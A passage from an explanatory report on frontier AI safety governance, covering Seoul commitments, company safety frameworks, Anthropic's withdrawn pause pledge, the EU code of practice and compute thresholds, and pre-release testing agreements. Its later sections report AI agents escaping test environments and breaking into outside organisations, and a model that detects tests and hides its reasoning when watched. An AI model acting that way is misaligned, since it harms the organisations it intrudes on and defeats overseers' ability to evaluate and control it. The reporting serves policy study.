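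- It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights.
- It continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve this, it doesn't develop or deploy the model at all.
- It publishes a safety framework, a document setting all this out, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

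The promise not to develop a model went well beyond the White House text. But the company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in its assessments. A company can also revise its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it could raise a threshold just as a model was about to cross it and still claim to be keeping its commitments.

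Some people doubted at the time that companies would comply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, to let a government institute test models before release. According to Politico, three of them had not yet provided access by late April 2024.

### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks share

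Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul deadline arrived. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had them by December 2025. All but Magic and Nvidia were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Unless they had published something that METR didn't count as a framework, they had missed the deadline by at least ten months.

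Most of the frameworks link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's version at the time, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

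METR's comparison shows how far the twelve frameworks have the same parts:

| Part of the framework | How many have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the company's compliance | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
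| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Company frameworks most often leave out the commitments that could burden a company most. All 16 original signatories promised at Seoul to halt both development and deployment if they could not reduce a risk enough. By December 2025, only six of them had frameworks with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the twelve frameworks also had no commitment to draw out a model's full ability in testing. Without such testing, a company may never find that its model has crossed a threshold.

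The Paris summit mattered to companies mainly as the deadline for these frameworks. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These did not address the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments.

### Clauses about competitors

A promise to halt could leave a company as the only cautious one. METR, which developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, expected this problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original advice that companies include an escape clause. A developer could continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that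 its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, had a narrow clause of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in 2025.

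These clauses make a pledge easier to make, and a company that can protect itself may be willing to promise more. However, one mistake can undo several pledges. If companies A and B both have such a clause, and A wrongly believes that B has dropped its safeguards, A may drop its own. B then has a real reason to do the same. Neither company has to show its evidence to an outsider before dropping its safeguards.

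### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, after its tests could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

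Anthropic had already relaxed some details of its policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past the policy's three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025).

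Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends, for the whole industry, the stronger security that would stop states from stealing model weights. It also no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptable. An appendix sets out when it would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields important to international security. The last row of the table describes the situation the appendix leaves out.

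| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
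| There is strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one rival is careless or secretive | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's old policy required strict safeguards unless the company had a reason to relax them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires more only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals. The change matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason for caution and is now a reason to carry on. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' protection does not take effect if even one competitor is secretive.

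To offset the change, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report.

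### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective-action problem. It adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research, while those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

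The company also found thresholds harder to use than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it says its own uncertainty made the case weak at a time when the political climate was turning against regulation (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the safeguards for later thresholds might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

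Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account. He says these policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give governments something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it gave staff across the company a shared target. But he thinks the next level required security that no company could achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. In his view, the prospect of such a demanding requirement put pressure on the company's risk assessments, since staff would have a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold.

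The two accounts have different implications for an agreement between companies. If Anthropic would pause if its rivals did, a way to verify the rivals' conduct could restore much of the old promise. Karnofsky allows that a slowdown might make sense if the rest of the industry behaved similarly, but he doesn't find this plausible and doubts that a company pausing alone would persuade anybody. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed itself to pausing.

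### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic has given up a useful promise. Deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have visibly broken that promise, drawing public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return.

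They also argue that if no company can be safe alone, as Anthropic says, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. It could also have kept more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. Since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, the new reports still rely heavily on its honesty.

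On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to view the change fairly positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought that keeping the pledge and using the escape clause would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it is better to admit that a promise won't hold than to keep it on paper. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, was more pessimistic. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME the change showed that Anthropic thought it had to move into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

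The honesty argument is a good reason to prefer the new text to a promise that Anthropic would have broken, but it is a weaker defence of having made the promise. Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a reputation for having constrained itself, then withdrew the pledge before it had ever required a pause. That makes it harder for any developer to persuade others that it won't withdraw a voluntary promise to pause when keeping it would require a significant sacrifice.

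### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some cited competitors' behaviour. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

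The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then graded each area from A to F against absolute standards. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

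| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. Two of the Seoul signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no full safety framework more than a year after the deadline. The reviewers also criticised the existing frameworks. They wanted measurable thresholds and independent audits, and they wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt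 a release without the executives' agreement.

OpenAI got 83 percent for its conduct on the White House commitments but a C in the Future of Life Institute's index. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured companies against what they had promised, while the index measures them against what its reviewers think safety requires. The institute works to reduce extreme risks from technology and has long campaigned for strong action on AI. Several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, warned alongside the results that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the index's indicators gives companies credit for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, and another gives them credit for answering the institute's own survey.

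The survey may also have affected the ranking. The five companies that answered it took the top five places, ahead of the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers also had less evidence about those that didn't. Mistral objected to the method for a different reason. It argued that the index penalises its practice of releasing model weights so that customers can add the safety controls they need. It also said that it is risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

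## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Many of the companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforced, have since signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. The code is voluntary and describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has applied to these models since 2 August 2025. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the Act and can fine companies that break it.

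Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that every company providing a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as chemical or biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which risks are acceptable, so the code's drafters had to negotiate both.

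### Drafting the code

The AI Office first planned to draft the code in private, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. After public and political pressure, it invited all interested parties to apply and appointed independent experts (13, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) to lead the drafting. A public consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants, more than two-thirds of them academics and individual experts, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

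Participants split into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it.

The companies that would have to follow the code also met the drafters separately, at a workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission named that workshop as one of the draft's two main sources, and it offered the companies further workshops after the third draft. The drafters had good reason to listen, since developers know which tests are practical and could refuse to sign. But private workshops let companies raise objections that the other participants couldn't hear or answer.

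| Text | Published | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Due by 28 November; 354 submissions |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Due by 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Due by 30 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that because of the short interval they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details. The Commission had expected to finish in April 2025 but published the final code only 23 days before the Act's duties began.

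### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change was the removal of key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurable signs that a company has kept a commitment. The chairs left them out of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), told participants not to expect them in the final version, and instead made the reporting commitments more precise. Under the final code, a company describes what it has done, and the AI Office judges whether that is adequate.

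This made the code more flexible but made compliance harder to check. KPIs would have provided in advance the kind of yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues had to write for the White House commitments. But an indicator written in 2025 could soon have become uninformative, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did.

The number of commitments that apply only to models with systemic risk also fell, from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final safety chapter. This drop alone doesn't show that the code became weaker, because drafters can merge commitments without removing any duties.

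BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that companies questioned whether the proposals were feasible, while civil society groups pressed for stronger rules on disclosing the use of copyrighted work. Dropping the KPIs fits what industry wanted, but the chairs may also have dropped them because testing methods were changing quickly.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

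The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations per second would take about 29 days to perform that many. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. One is its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model afterwards. Therefore:

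training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies this to three invented models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the EU's threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, fewer than the smallest model in the table.

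American rules have tended to use a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. State laws in California and New York use the same figure. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

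| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that the total compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers divide training compute among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Some of these models would fall outside the Act because companies won't offer them in Europe. The forecast also leaves out models that other companies modify, some of which the Act might cover.

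This growth is a problem for the code because its drafters wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier to contest, or consider measures of capability as well.

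Another option is a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer couldn't be sure whether its model was covered without knowing what its rivals were training. A moving threshold would also exempt older models as bigger ones appeared, even though a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out.

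### Compute after pre-training

Training compute was a better guide to capability when developers used most of it for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also use large amounts to have models practise solving problems. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 8 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them, this adds about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, because writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes another six. The total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The Act counts this later training, but an outsider who knew only the size of the pre-training data would put the model below the threshold.

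Even if training compute is measured accurately, two models with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do. Compute spent on practice can improve a model's programming or mathematics much more than the same amount spent on further pre-training.

Inference is a bigger problem because its compute does not count toward the training total. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Letting it write 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses about a hundred times as much compute for that answer but does not bring the model any closer to the Act's threshold. Kumar and Manning assume that the share of AI compute used to train released models will fall from 40 percent in 2025 and 2026 to 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

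The code partly makes up for this. Companies can use inference compute as well as training compute to decide when to run extra tests, and they must update their risk assessment if further training or more inference compute materially changes what a model can do. These provisions apply only to models already classed as posing systemic risk, so a small model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for longer could still not be covered.

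### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter must write a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must define measurable levels of risk for the main dangers, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached.

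Before putting a model on the market, the company must assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they are acceptable. The report includes the results of the relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen examples from each, so that officials can see how the model behaved. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version on time. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

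A company that signs the code may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, the code makes no exception for cases where competitors act recklessly. Anthropic therefore remained bound by the code's commitment after February 2026, when it dropped its own broader pledge to pause. Each company chooses its own standard of acceptable risk, but it has to justify that standard to a regulator.

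Companies must also protect models from theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download. They must give independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company that used no independent evaluator before release must explain why an exception applied.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

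| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also requires companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and "computational resources", and management bodies must oversee how these are allocated. It does not specify what percentage of its resources a company must devote to safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these provisions, focuses on who should hold each responsibility because it finds that this most needs clarification.

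These rules would have addressed only part of the Superalignment team's problem at OpenAI. When the team asked for more compute, OpenAI's head of research delivered the refusals. The simplest way to comply with the code is to put an executive who doesn't run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. But the code requires compute for managing the risks of a company's own models, so a company could provide all of it and still give very little to research on aligning future systems.

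### Who signed, and what they gained

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Anthropic, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

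Meta refused to sign the code. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The AI Act still applies to any general-purpose model that these companies put on the European market.

Signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. It must also report what it does instead and explain why that satisfies the Act, for example by comparing its measures with those in the code one by one. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta.

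At first, if a signatory hadn't implemented everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it still has to obey the Act and loses the easier way of proving that it does. Withdrawing from a voluntary pledge, by contrast, can free a company from its promise altogether.

A signature is weak evidence of what a company does. Mistral has signed the whole code, yet the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 found that the company still had no full safety framework. This doesn't prove a breach, because the safety duties apply only to companies that have a model with systemic risk. Signatories also send their full frameworks only to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary.

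### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers during the first year of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to correct problems and restrict a model's access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

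For a company with a turnover of 30 billion euros, the maximum fine is 900 million. In the two-company game, a company gained 2 billion by racing past a cautious rival, so a fine of this size would not deter it even if detection were certain. A ban on all the company's models could be a much larger penalty, putting 6 billion euros a year at risk if it earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe. European customers would also lose the models, which might make the Commission reluctant to impose a ban.

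The AI Office also has new ways to learn about breaches. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent scientific experts. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for a whistleblowing channel in 2025.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part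 in informal talks. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate its model directly.

The first major dispute concerns incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

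Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The argument against the exemption is that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks that arise while they develop models with systemic risk, so an escape during a test could show that a company had assessed those risks badly. The code supports a broad reading, since its signatories agree to manage risk and report incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot give the AI Office powers it lacks under the Act. If companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the AI Office will have little control over internal tests, even though agents have already escaped from them and attacked outsiders.

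On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that officials had learned of some from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This exposes a weakness in the code's deadlines. They start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have longer to report than one that notices immediately.

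Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company. A formal case could cause trouble with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

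The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. In 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act, along with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. In November 2026, Uuk reports, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' statements about compute use and test results. Applying the threshold depends on such statements. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁴ would appear to fall below it, and the AI Office would need the company's training records or evidence from its cloud provider to discover the difference.

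## Agreements to let outsiders test models before release

Most outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the two sides have to negotiate terms. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it can evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees. OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. Since then, agreements have expanded from short tests of a single model to evaluators working in a company's offices for weeks or months.

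### What a testing agreement has to settle

The parties must agree on which version of a model the testers receive. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to fix problems, but the developer may change the model afterwards. Testing the final version avoids this but may leave only a few days before launch. OpenAI gave testers both for its o3 model, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) lets developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

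Developers and testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while tests with them off show what it could do for someone who had stolen it or got around its protections. OpenAI (2026) lowers safeguards in some hacking tests for this reason. Such tests can be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners.

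The conclusions testers can draw also depend on what else they see. They can learn why a model did something from its written reasoning, or "chain of thought", and how the company reached its own conclusions from internal documents and conversations with staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

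An evaluator with this much information has to keep it safe. METR monitors its systems for signs of unauthorised access and tests its security at least once a year (METR, 2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. In its list of updates, METR says it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

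An agreement also has to settle who pays and who may publish. OpenAI gives assessors money or subsidised compute, according to Stan Ventures, and does not tie payment to favourable results. It reviews their drafts to remove proprietary or dangerous information. If testers find a flaw, they can report it to the company and sometimes to the public, but the company normally decides whether to release the model.

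### Testing by the American and British governments

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the Department of Commerce now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, to learn how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two security flaws.

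CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. But its testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. An intruder could have used it to control the computer systems the agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testing made the product safer, but customers may already have been using it when CAISI found the flaws.

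In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. By then CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often remove or reduce safeguards for these tests, which officials can run in classified settings. The announcement doesn't specify how long before release CAISI must receive a model, and it doesn't promise that results will be published.

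CAISI's findings can lead a company to improve or delay a model, but officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In May the administration was considering an order or legislation to formalise its oversight of high-risk AI. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release, so a developer could still decline.

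Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but the government has other interests in the companies. Besides finding dangers, CAISI is meant to be industry's main contact in Washington and to help officials understand international competition in AI. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to loosen safeguards on military uses of its models. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to tell officials in detail about its models' weaknesses.

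Britain's AI Security Institute had little access in early 2024, but by September 2025 OpenAI was giving it deep access. TMCnet reports that the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using unreleased variants with some protections removed. It also saw OpenAI's internal policies and could read the reasoning of monitoring models. The two sides met weekly, and the institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain models.

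In these two cases, the British institute had broader access than CAISI. It examined how OpenAI's safeguards worked as well as whether an attacker could defeat them. However, both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither body appears to have had the power to delay the products.

### When testers cannot tell whether a model is safe

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours. The testers found that about half the time Astra recognised it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its chain of thought when told that people were reading it. Both main methods for checking a model, watching its behaviour and reading its reasoning, had therefore become less reliable.

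Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see it misbehave in 5 percent of all tests. If it recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour. Testers can't correct the 5 percent figure by doubling it, because they don't know how the model would have behaved in the tests it recognised.

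80,000 Hours doesn't identify the testers. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, but its list of updates includes none for Astra. The testers reportedly could not tell whether Astra was dangerous, which is different from finding that it was. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

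A testing agreement needs a rule for inconclusive results. Such a result allows the release if testers have to show that the model is dangerous before the company will delay, but prevents it if the developer has to show that the model is safe. This rule will decide more releases as models get better at recognising tests, because more results will be inconclusive.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

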